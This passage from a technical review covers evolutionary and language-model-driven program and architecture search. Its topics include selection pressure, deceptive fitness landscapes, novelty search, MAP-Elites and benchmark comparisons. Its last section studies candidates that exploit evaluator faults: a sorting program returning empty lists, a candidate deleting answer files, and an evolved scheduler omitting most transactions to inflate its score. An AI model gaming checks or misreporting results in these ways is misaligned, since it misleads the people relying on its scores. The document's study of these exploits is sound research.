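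Later architecture searches adopted the rule of removing the oldest network, sometimes in modified form. *EENA* (2019) removes the worst network with probability $\lambda$ and the oldest otherwise, so $\lambda$ adjusts how fast the population converges. *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021) uses ageing evolution as a baseline. These uses show that the rule is practical, but the evidence for removing the oldest network rather than the worst comes from Real and colleagues' own comparisons.

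### When fast convergence is the right choice

Preserving diversity uses up evaluations, so it is worthwhile only if the search runs long enough to benefit. Suppose an engineer can run 500 evaluations, split into ten generations of 50 candidates. With tournaments of two, a takeover takes about eight generations, which leaves about two for refinement. With the 60 per cent rule, it would take about 39, so the search would end while still spreading its evaluations over mediocre candidates.

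Fast convergence also works when a single path of small improvements leads to the best solution, or when mutation can quickly restore what selection discards. Goldberg and Deb describe this strategy as taking the good pieces early and recovering the missing ones later. They consider it a losing strategy when several missing pieces must return together. It fails even worse on problems where better scores lead away from the best solution, which the next section covers. A compromise is to start with weak selection and strengthen it as the search proceeds, so that genes with small effects are not lost while the important ones are still converging.

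The right selection pressure also depends on what else preserves diversity. Real and colleagues tried five combinations of population size and sample size for ageing evolution. Samples of 25 from a population of 100 worked best, ahead of samples of 2 and 50.

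## When better scores lead away from the best solution

A search with an exact evaluator and a varied population can still stall if its improving steps all lead away from the best solution. A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours, the candidates one mutation away. In the eight-network example, the fully trained 12-block convolution network, which scored 92, was a local optimum. A mutation that switched the block type would have reached the 12-block attention network, which scored 95, in one step. Whether a candidate is a local optimum therefore depends on the mutation operator.

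Many local optima do little harm because a slightly larger mutation gets past them. Deception is more serious because the scores steer the search away from the best candidate. Lehman and Stanley (2011) write in *Abandoning Objectives* that David Goldberg originally defined deception in terms of crossover in 1987, calling a problem deceptive if small pieces that score well do not combine into the best solution. They instead call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

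### The five-bit trap

A trap function scores a string of bits by the number of ones in it.

| Ones in the string | Number of such strings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The best string is 11111, but each additional 1 lowers the score until the fifth. The sixteen strings with a 0 in the first position average 2.0, while the sixteen with a 1 there average 1.375. The other positions give the same averages, so a search that compared them would choose 0 in every position. Strings that begin with 0000 also average more than strings that begin with 1111 (3.5 versus 2.5).

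A hill climber scores all the neighbours of its current string, moves to the best one, and stops when none is better. On this function it finds 11111 only if it starts there or at one of the five strings with four ones. From the other 26 strings it ends at 00000.

A population with crossover also moves away from the best solution, 11111. Suppose a large population contains all 32 strings equally often, and a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Selection raises the share of 11111 from 3.1 to 9.3 per cent. Crossover then builds each child by taking each bit at random from one of two parents, which breaks up most copies of 11111 and cuts its share to 3.0 per cent. The share of 00000 rises to 8.0 per cent, because other high-scoring strings contain most of its zeros. After a second generation, the share of 11111 falls to 1.8 per cent.

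Any search could try all 32 strings, so researchers make the test harder by adding up the scores of many such blocks. Ten blocks have 50 bits and about 10^15 possible strings. The formula in *iBOA* (2008) gives them one global optimum and $2^{10} - 1$, or 1,023, other local optima. A hill climber that starts at random gets all ten blocks right about once in 19 million attempts. The string of 50 zeros scores 40 out of 50, which might look good to an engineer who did not know the maximum. To improve it, a mutation has to flip all five bits of a block at once. If each bit has a 2 per cent chance of flipping, this happens in any given block about once in 300 million children.

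Some algorithms overcome traps by learning which bits belong together and passing them on as a unit. Few engineers will meet a function this misleading. *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* describes traps as adversarial tests, on the reasoning that an algorithm that solves them can also solve problems that are no harder.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley tried a different remedy, which removes the score from selection altogether. Novelty search describes each candidate by its behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up, and favours parents whose behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours:

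$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has left. The search still checks every candidate against the goal, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

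Suppose $k$ is 3 and a robot stops in a corner, within one unit of where three earlier robots stopped. Its novelty is at most 1. Another robot that stops 40 units from each of the three nearest earlier stopping points has a novelty of 40, even if it ends further from the goal.

The main experiment evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. It used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. One version rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending somewhere new, and a third chose parents at random.

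On a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and search guided by the distance score both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the distance-guided search about 56,000. On a harder maze, whose dead ends come close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Distance-guided search succeeded in only three, no better than random selection, which succeeded in four.

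The route to the goal first leads away from it. A robot that turns back from a dead end finishes further from the goal than one that stays there, so selection removes it before its descendants can learn the rest of the route. This failure is not proxy exploitation, because the distance score is exact and a robot that reaches the goal gets the highest value. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have ended there. The easiest way to reach a new place is then to get better at avoiding walls, which a robot also needs to do to reach the goal.

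This works because the number of possible networks is unlimited but the maze has a limited number of places to stop, so many different networks produce the same behaviour. More diversity among the networks would probably not have been enough, because NEAT already uses fitness sharing to preserve diversity, and the version with the distance score still failed.

In a second experiment, the networks controlled a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, the best walkers averaged 4.0 metres under novelty search and 2.9 metres when the search rewarded distance. More than 40 per cent of the distance-driven runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. Falling forward easily gains a little distance, but it does not lead to walking.

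### When novelty is the wrong guide

Novelty search can fail to find a solution when there are too many ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could leave it and stop anywhere in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could earn a high novelty score without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding robots for ending closer to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100, so the result is no reason to return to that score.

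The behaviour description is also a proxy that an engineer has to design. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That description treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical, although one may be in a dead end and the other on the right path. The amount of detail mattered much less. A description with 200 positions along the robot's route worked about as well as the final position alone. A grid of only 16 squares still led to solutions, but took about three times as many evaluations.

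A good description is harder to find for most searches in machine learning. Lehman and Stanley warn that classification lacks the natural limits that walls and physics impose on a robot. If an engineer described a classifier by its predictions on 1,000 validation images, a network could look new just by making mistakes that no other network makes.

Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest handing its best results to an ordinary search, or rewarding novelty and the score together. They report that in Mouret's 2009 tests on the maze, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both found more exact ones.

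### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity methods look for many different candidates that are each good of their kind. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), does this with a grid. The engineer chooses a few features of behaviour, divides each into ranges, and so creates a cell for every combination. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random occupied cell and mutate the candidate in it.
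2. Measure the child's score and its features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Keep the child if the cell is empty or the child beats the candidate already there.

A candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so a low score does not remove it if it is the best of its kind. The trap function shows what this can achieve. Take a trap of 20 bits, which scores 20 for all ones and otherwise 19 minus the number of ones. Let the grid have one cell for each number of ones, and let each mutation flip one bit. Starting from all zeros, a hill climber never moves. MAP-Elites keeps a string with one 1, then a string with two, and so on, although each scores less than the last. If $k$ is the length of the trap, the average number of children it needs to reach the best string is

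$$k\left((k+1)\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j} - k\right)$$

which is about 1,100 for 20 bits, out of a million possible strings.

But this success depends on choosing the right feature. If the grid used the values of the first two bits instead, it would have four cells, each holding a string with zeros in the other 18 positions. Adding a 1 in any of those positions would lower the score without moving the string to a different cell, so the search would stall as the hill climber does. An engineer who doesn't know the route to the best solution can't be sure of choosing features that preserve it.

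Adding features makes it more likely that one of them matters, but the grid grows quickly. Six features with ten ranges each give a million cells, and most evaluations then go to kinds of candidate that nobody wants. The search can also exploit a feature such as program length, because a mutation can fill a new cell by adding lines that do nothing. As in crowding, candidates with lucky scores stay in their cells, so a large grid can preserve many of them.

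Even so, the method is useful for more than finding a single best solution. Mouret and Clune point out that the filled grid gives an engineer alternatives, for example when a robot's usual behaviour stops working. They called their experimental data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance. Some searches in which a language model writes the candidates use similar archives.

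### Whether architecture spaces are deceptive

The benchmark spaces for architecture search look much easier than the trap or the hard maze. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) ran a hill climber from each of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201. Each architecture has 24 neighbours, because a mutation can replace any of its six operations with one of four others. The benchmark contains three training runs per architecture, so they could compare single-run scores with the less noisy three-run averages. They also replaced the accuracies with random numbers. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

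| Scores | Local optima | Starts that reached the best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4 |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7 |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7 |

The last row gives the theoretical prediction for a space without structure, where each architecture has a 1 in 25 chance of beating its 24 neighbours. That would produce 625 local optima. The real space has far fewer, so neighbouring architectures tend to have similar accuracies.

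Noise adds false optima because a lucky score can make an ordinary architecture look like a peak, and an unlucky one can hide a better neighbour. Some premature convergence in architecture search therefore comes from the evaluator and would disappear with more reliable scores. Restarting also helps. Even when each architecture is scored from a single training run, ten random starts have about a 50 per cent chance of including one that reaches the best score.

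White, Nolen and Savani then gave several methods 300 evaluations each on two larger benchmarks, NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301. With the less noisy scores, hill climbing beat random search, the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues, and two forms of Bayesian optimisation. With the usual noise, hill climbing performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) independently found that a simple local search kept up with leading evolutionary algorithms over thousands of evaluations when the goal was to balance accuracy against network size. When evolution led during the search, its lead often disappeared on new data.

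A problem with few local optima can still be deceptive, since a single trap has only one besides the best string. A more direct test is to correlate each candidate's score with its distance from the best candidate. By the usual convention, a correlation of 0.15 or more marks a misleading problem and one of −0.15 or less a straightforward one. The five-bit trap has a correlation of 0.59. *Fitness Landscape Analysis of a Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search Space* (Tao and Bang, 2024) reports values between −0.22 and −0.32 for the NAS-Bench-201 architectures on three image data sets. Among the local optima alone, the values were between −0.62 and −0.87, so the better ones tend to lie closer to the best architecture. On CIFAR-10, the better local optima could also be reached from more starting points.

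Several other studies support this. In *Neuroevolution Landscapes and Trajectories*, Ochoa describes this space as rugged but with few local optima, most of them easy to escape. She reports that iterated local search, which makes a random change at each local optimum and climbs again, can beat more elaborate evolutionary and reinforcement-learning methods. In *Channel Configuration for Neural Architecture* (2023), Thomson, Ochoa and colleagues found the same simple method competitive for choosing the number of channels in each layer. *A Local Optima Network Analysis of the Feedforward Neural Architecture Space* (2022) covers every network with up to three layers of up to ten units. On all but one data set, the local optima formed a single funnel, in which small jumps between ever better optima lead to the same end point.

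In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) mapped more than 1,500 landscapes. Those for hyperparameters were smooth and nearly single-peaked, while those for architectures had considerably more local optima, so they expected architecture search to need specialised methods. But the hill-climbing results suggest that architecture search is easier than the number of local optima implies, at least on these benchmarks.

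The benchmarks may be easy because they are small and carefully designed. Researchers can count every local optimum only when every candidate has been scored. In NAS-Bench-201, no architecture is more than six mutations from the best one, and a fixed outer network surrounds every cell. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) notes that local search is strong, especially in smaller spaces. White and colleagues say in their survey that it also does well in large ones. However, the study they cite for this introduced NAS-Bench-301, whose predicted accuracies may hide local optima that real training would reveal.

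Open-ended spaces of programs look rougher. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) examined algorithms that language models wrote for several design tasks. The landscapes had many peaks, particularly for heuristics that solve combinatorial problems, but many of these peaks had similar scores, so a search stuck on one may lose little. On Mountain Car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to climb it, most programs scored badly, a few scored very well, and almost none fell in between, so the score gives a search little guidance until it happens to produce one of the good programs.

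## Search in which a language model writes the candidates

Random edits usually break source code. A language model can change ordinary code in sensible ways, so a search that uses one as its mutation operator can take larger steps. But every candidate then uses thousands of tokens and reflects the biases of one or a few models.

### How the systems work

FunSearch set the pattern for these systems in 2024, and AlphaEvolve applied it on a larger scale to algorithms and hardware. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so researchers often study OpenEvolve, an open version, or Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, which is designed to need fewer candidates.

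In each iteration, the system picks a parent program and usually a few others from its archive of scored programs, favouring a mix of high scores and variety. The prompt contains the task description, the parent's code, the other programs and often feedback from earlier evaluations. The model replies with a list of edits or a complete new file, and the system scores and archives the resulting program.

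A common test task is to write a program that places 26 circles in a unit square without overlap and maximizes the sum of their radii. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) includes one prompt for this task. The prompt gives the model the target of 2.635, the current program and its score of 2.377, and several hints, such as varying the sizes of the circles and using the corners.

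Such hints can matter as much as the search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve on this task three times with its standard hints and three times with almost none. ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' published result in all three runs with the standard hints, but in only one of the other three.

The systems keep their programs diverse in several ways. FunSearch evolves separate islands of programs and puts several earlier programs into one prompt so that the model can combine them. OpenEvolve also uses islands, along with an archive. ShinkaEvolve rejects new programs that resemble existing ones too closely. Some systems also alternate between several language models, partly for variety and partly to save money.

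### Mutation without selection

Islands and archives counter the loss of diversity that selection causes, but a language model's edits can narrow a search even without selection. Gurkan and colleagues isolated this effect with chains of 300 mutations in which they kept every valid program, whatever its quality. The programs steer an agent through a grid and are written in a small language with four actions, three directions, four tests (such as whether a wall lies ahead), and commands for branching, looping and running steps in order.

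The researchers separated structure from detail by reducing each program to a skeleton, which keeps the branches and loops but replaces every specific action, test and direction with a placeholder. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87 per cent of the 150 chains of mutations, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so nearly every mutation repeated an earlier skeleton.

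For comparison, they ran a classical operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code. It produced about 143 skeletons per chain, so roughly half of its mutations also returned to an old structure. Still, this shows that the programming language allows far more variety than the model usually produced. The table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four wordings and over 150 chains for the classical operator.

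| Change requested | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (classical operator) | 270 | 143 |

The three wordings that stalled all ask for slight changes, so part of the effect comes from the model following its instructions. A classical operator restricted to small changes would have been a closer comparison. But small changes alone would not explain how often the model returned to the same programs. An operator that randomly changed one of ten details, each with three alternatives, would undo its previous change only once in thirty steps on average. The model's chains contained many short cycles, and one representative chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

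Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all sharing one skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons, more than the classical operator's average. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. These comparisons rest on one chain for each combination of model and wording, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

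Gurkan and colleagues describe the narrowing as intrinsic to mutation by language models, but the exceptions suggest that a suitable model or wording can largely avoid it. Finding one takes some testing, because wordings with nearly the same meaning gave very different results. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a few chains without selection before starting a search that uses a lot of compute.

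The experiment has other limits. It used a purpose-built language, and models might vary Python more because they have seen far more of it. The researchers compared only the text of the programs, but two programs with the same skeleton can behave differently. In a real search, the system also keeps drawing parents from the archive and shows the model other programs, which may break the cycles.

### Searches that stay close to good solutions

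Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, did not find that the models producing the most novel candidates got the best results, which suggests that narrowing the search does not always do harm. They ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, bin packing, fitting equations and improving prompts. They drew parents from the top fifth of the population, with probability proportional to score. Each model had two runs per task, and each run had 30 generations of 10 candidates, for 72,000 candidates in all.

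A model's ability to solve a task directly, measured by the best of twelve attempts, predicted part of its final search result, but the novelty of its candidates predicted almost none of it. On a 60-city route-planning task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B did about equally well without a search. During the search, Gemini's candidates clustered in one region and kept improving, while Mistral's stayed varied but improved little. Across all the models, novelty made a new best score more likely only when the candidates in a generation were close together.

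The share of candidates that beat their parents was the best predictor at the level of single mutations. Adding it to a statistical model with direct ability and edit size raised the explained variance from 20 to 37 per cent. This is partly circular, because a run with frequent improvements will usually end with a high score.

In a second experiment, which avoids the circularity, Zhang and colleagues had another model write some of the candidates. This model was about as good at solving the tasks directly, but its candidates improved on their parents less often. The search did worse on route planning and bin packing as this model wrote more of the candidates, though the effect was weaker when the search optimized prompts. The models may also differ in other ways, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

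These results do not show that narrowing is harmless. A search of 300 candidates favours fast convergence and is too short to show whether a more varied search would have overtaken it later. The models, such as GPT-4o, were also old by 2026. Staying close to a good solution is useful as long as the edits keep improving it, but many of Gurkan and colleagues' chains cycled without improving.

### Architectures that a model proposes and a conventional search improves

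*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows what an engineer can do when a model's proposals stop improving. In the first phase of their system, AgentNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to eight networks at a time and the settings for training them. The system trains each network for 30 per cent of its planned epochs, adds the result to a leaderboard and shows the leaderboard to the model. After at most 160 evaluations, it trains the best eight in full and picks one by validation score.

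In the second phase, the model builds the search space by dividing the chosen network into as many as 20 slots and writing up to eight alternative modules for each. In the third phase, a conventional algorithm, the ageing evolution of Real and colleagues, searches the combinations using at most another 160 evaluations.

Most of the quality comes from the first phase. Starting from a standard published network, the second and third phases together reached an error of 22.0 per cent on a task with tiled images. With the same number of evaluations, the model's own proposals reached 11.2 per cent, and they also did better on three of the four other tasks where the comparison was possible.

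To test whether the conventional search adds anything, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The third phase significantly reduced the average test error on three of them: from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent on the tiled images, from 47.4 to 45.2 on images projected onto a sphere, and from 36.6 to 34.6 on predicting the outcome of chess games. On the other three tasks, the average test error rose slightly. On two of those, the median validation error fell, so the search improved the proxy without improving the target.

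This test compares 160 evaluations with up to 320, so the larger budget could explain some of the gain. A separate experiment held the budget equal by letting the model keep proposing networks instead of switching. Switching gave better results for several combinations of task and model, but not all. Jeong and colleagues attribute the plateau to the model writing each network as a fresh proposal and not systematically testing combinations of parts.

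The model's biases can also carry over into the search space. On a fluid-flow task, every important alternative that Sonnet wrote kept the original network's central operation, so there was nothing useful to select in the third phase. A larger Claude model included a different operation, and the search selected it.

Random search did about as well as evolution within the search spaces the model built, with each winning on three of the six tasks. Good proposals and a good search space seem to matter more here than the evolutionary algorithm.

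### More runs or longer runs

Comparisons between evolutionary systems are hard to trust because most papers run each system only once or a few times. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and two newer strategies, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks. Each run used GPT-5 mini and lasted 200 iterations. During the search, EvoX changes its selection rule and AdaEvolve adapts its strategy.

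Search strategies can rank differently on one run than on the best of many, even without measurement error. Suppose one strategy's final scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while another's average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The first is better on average if the engineer runs each strategy once. The best of 40 runs averages about 12.2 for the first and 13.3 for the second. The second has the higher average best score from four runs onwards.

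The table shows two tasks on which the order changed. Cloudcast is a planner for sending data between cloud regions, scored by cost. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Higher scores are better on both tasks. In the table, Cloudcast scores are multiplied by 1,000 and Heilbronn scores by 100.

| Strategy | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
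|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |

The Cloudcast reversal is probably exaggerated, because a later audit of what appear to be the same runs found that EvoX's best program reported its own costs incorrectly. The Heilbronn evaluator checks the output properly, so that reversal is more reliable, though much smaller. Each best-of-40 figure also depends on a single winning run, so another 40 runs could produce a different ranking.

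The best way to divide a budget between the number of runs and the length of each run also varied. With about 800 candidates on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Even with ten times the budget, EvoX gained nothing on this task after 60 iterations per run. Oved and colleagues found these splits by replaying finished runs and have no way to predict them.

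### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Papers usually compare evolution with independent sampling by giving both the same number of candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) shows that this lets evolution use many more tokens. An evolutionary candidate took about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000, because its prompt contains only the task description. The evolutionary prompt also contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run.

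They therefore gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens, which let independent sampling make nearly six times as many attempts. They also removed exploits, one of which had made evolution look five times better on the transaction-scheduling task. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was then 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task, including one narrow loss. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn task, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent.

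They repeated part of the experiment with two other models. The table gives evolution's lead in per cent for the same number of tokens, from the weakest to the strongest of the three strategies.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23 to 28 | 17 to 26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4 | 1 to 7 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5 | not tested | 53 to 59 |
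| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4 | not tested | 15 to 25 |
| PRISM | 0 | not tested | 6 to 15 |

Evolution's average lead was 7 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 30 per cent with Gemini. On Cloudcast, the same change of model raised the lead from almost nothing to more than 50 per cent. Whether evolution is worth the tokens it uses therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

Measuring the budget in tokens instead of candidates also changes the results less than the paper's argument suggests. With GPT-5 mini and without the exploits, evolution's average lead was already only 9 per cent at equal numbers of candidates, and the two methods were within 5 per cent of each other in 11 of the 15 combinations. With Gemini, switching to tokens reduced the lead only from 31 to 30 per cent. Independent sampling had mostly stopped improving, so six times as many attempts helped it little.

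Oved and colleagues add that their comparison favours independent sampling because it stops when the 8,000 independent samples per task run out. By then, evolution has used only about a fifth of its recorded runs and is still improving. The final doubling of the number of independent samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6 per cent on any task. They therefore treat evolution's leads as lower bounds. However, they picked the best number of evolutionary runs for each budget after seeing the results, which favours evolution.

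Percentage leads are also hard to interpret across tasks. On circle packing, a 4 per cent lead is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, while AlphaEvolve's result and a later record differ by about 0.0001. A 4 per cent lead therefore matters to a mathematician trying to set a record, though an engineer who wants a usable program might ignore it.

### Simpler searches with the same models

Gideoni and colleagues tested a method they call sequential conditioned sampling, which falls between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system. It generates a batch of programs, picks some at random from those that ran without errors, and puts them into the prompt for the next batch. It does not favour high-scoring programs until the end, when it returns the best one.

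Gideoni and colleagues gave the sequential method, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve a budget of 20 dollars each on nine mathematical problems. The sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The results show that the methods perform similarly but don't establish which is best, because the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and single runs can be misleading.

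Their Heilbronn result helps explain the exception in the IBM experiments. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential sampling 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's published score. Seeing earlier programs evidently helps on this problem, but a system that selects them by score was not necessary.

Hill Sampling, the method of Beck and colleagues, goes to the opposite extreme and uses only the highest-scoring program so far. It asks the model for 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, replaces the program if one of the edits scores at least as well, and repeats. It has no archive and no protection for diversity. For comparison, Beck and colleagues also sampled edits of the original program without ever replacing it. Both methods show the model one program at a time, so comparing them at an equal number of attempts is fairer than it was in the IBM experiments.

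On circle packing, Hill Sampling beat repeated edits of the original program and reached 2.63598308, slightly above the best published result. Hill Sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's published score on the Erdős minimum-overlap problem, where the goal is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Beck and colleagues then added features of larger systems one at a time, including several parents, deliberately dissimilar programs and 64 separate subpopulations. None gave a significant improvement, and most made the results worse.

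They tested those additions on only one problem, chosen because it needs few rounds, with a few runs per method. They also did not run OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve themselves. Their third problem shows how a search without diversity can get stuck, although the other methods they tried did no better. The task was to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences and few distinct sums. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and include numbers in the thousands or millions. All the methods stopped at about 95 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. A different model, told that good sets are sparse and given no starting program, reached 99 per cent.

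Simple search methods are just as vulnerable to noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues searched for agentic scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question, and scored them on competition mathematics. The winning scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, a system called ADAS and independent sampling all lost more than 10 per cent in accuracy from the validation questions to the test questions, while a plain majority vote over repeated answers lost about 5 per cent. When the researchers scored the winners ten times instead of three, their validation accuracy also fell, and ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were no longer distinguishable. Rescoring the most promising scaffolds before choosing one gave independent sampling a better winner, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

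### The case for the larger systems

Evolutionary systems have produced some results that simple methods have not reproduced. One example involves the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. With a budget of 20 dollars, Gideoni and colleagues' two baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its developers gave it more specialist knowledge. Its result shows that the whole system works on a problem where solutions keep improving over a long search, but not how much its archive or selection rule contributed.

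The ShinkaEvolve paper emphasises how few candidates the method needs. This matters when evaluating a candidate takes more compute than writing it, as in architecture search. Counting only the model's tokens would then undervalue a method that uses more tokens per candidate to write better candidates.

Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on ten hard optimisation problems with 50 candidates each, and both simple baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Fifty candidates may be too few for an archive to help. But Gideoni and colleagues also cite Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proofs of open theorems and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve.

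The way a problem is formulated can limit the result whichever search method is used. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved to 0.3482 on the same 20-dollar budget, a gain more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's over the earlier record of 0.3523.

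## Candidates that exploit faults in the evaluator

Researchers found exploits in evolutionary searches long before language models wrote the candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, many of them exploits. The table describes five.

| What the researcher wanted | What the score measured | What evolved |
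|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault |
| Simulated creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that stood still |
| The same, with a corrected score | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A heavy head on a long pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air |
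| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Brakes that stop a landing aircraft smoothly | Mechanical stress in a simulation | Braking forces so large that the simulator's number overflowed and came out as zero |

In the first four cases the code worked as written, but the score left out part of what the researcher wanted. In the last, the simulator had a bug. In every case the exploit was easier to reach than the intended solution. For example, it is easier to evolve a tall body that falls over than the coordinated limbs needed to walk.

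Repairing one fault often exposed another, as happened with the two jumping scores. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the winning candidate placed every atom at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next winner broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

An exploit can also corrupt the scores of other candidates. In one program-repair experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others that were still broken.

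Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. Experiments that repeat the same search many times can measure that frequency.

### A scheduler that left out 297 of 300 transactions

The best-documented recent case comes from the transaction-scheduling task on which Oved and colleagues ran three LLM evolutionary searches. Database transactions that use the same data can delay one another, so their order affects the total time they take, called the makespan. Each candidate program had to order three workloads of 100 transactions, and its score was

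$$\frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

The evaluator checked only that the returned list was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, so a program could shorten the makespan by leaving some out. The table shows the best program from 40 runs of each strategy.

| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
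| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's winner scored 5.06 times as much as the best program from independent sampling. In a later audit, Oved and colleagues credited each run only with its best program that scheduled every transaction, and the ratio fell to 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over the other strategies therefore disappeared. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates would not have revealed this, because the exploit appeared early in the search and the ratio was 5.06 either way.

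Averaging over runs did not reveal the exploit either. AdaEvolve runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If the two AdaEvolve runs that ended with the three-transaction exploit both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three strategies. A median would have been much less sensitive to those two runs.

### How selection spreads an exploit

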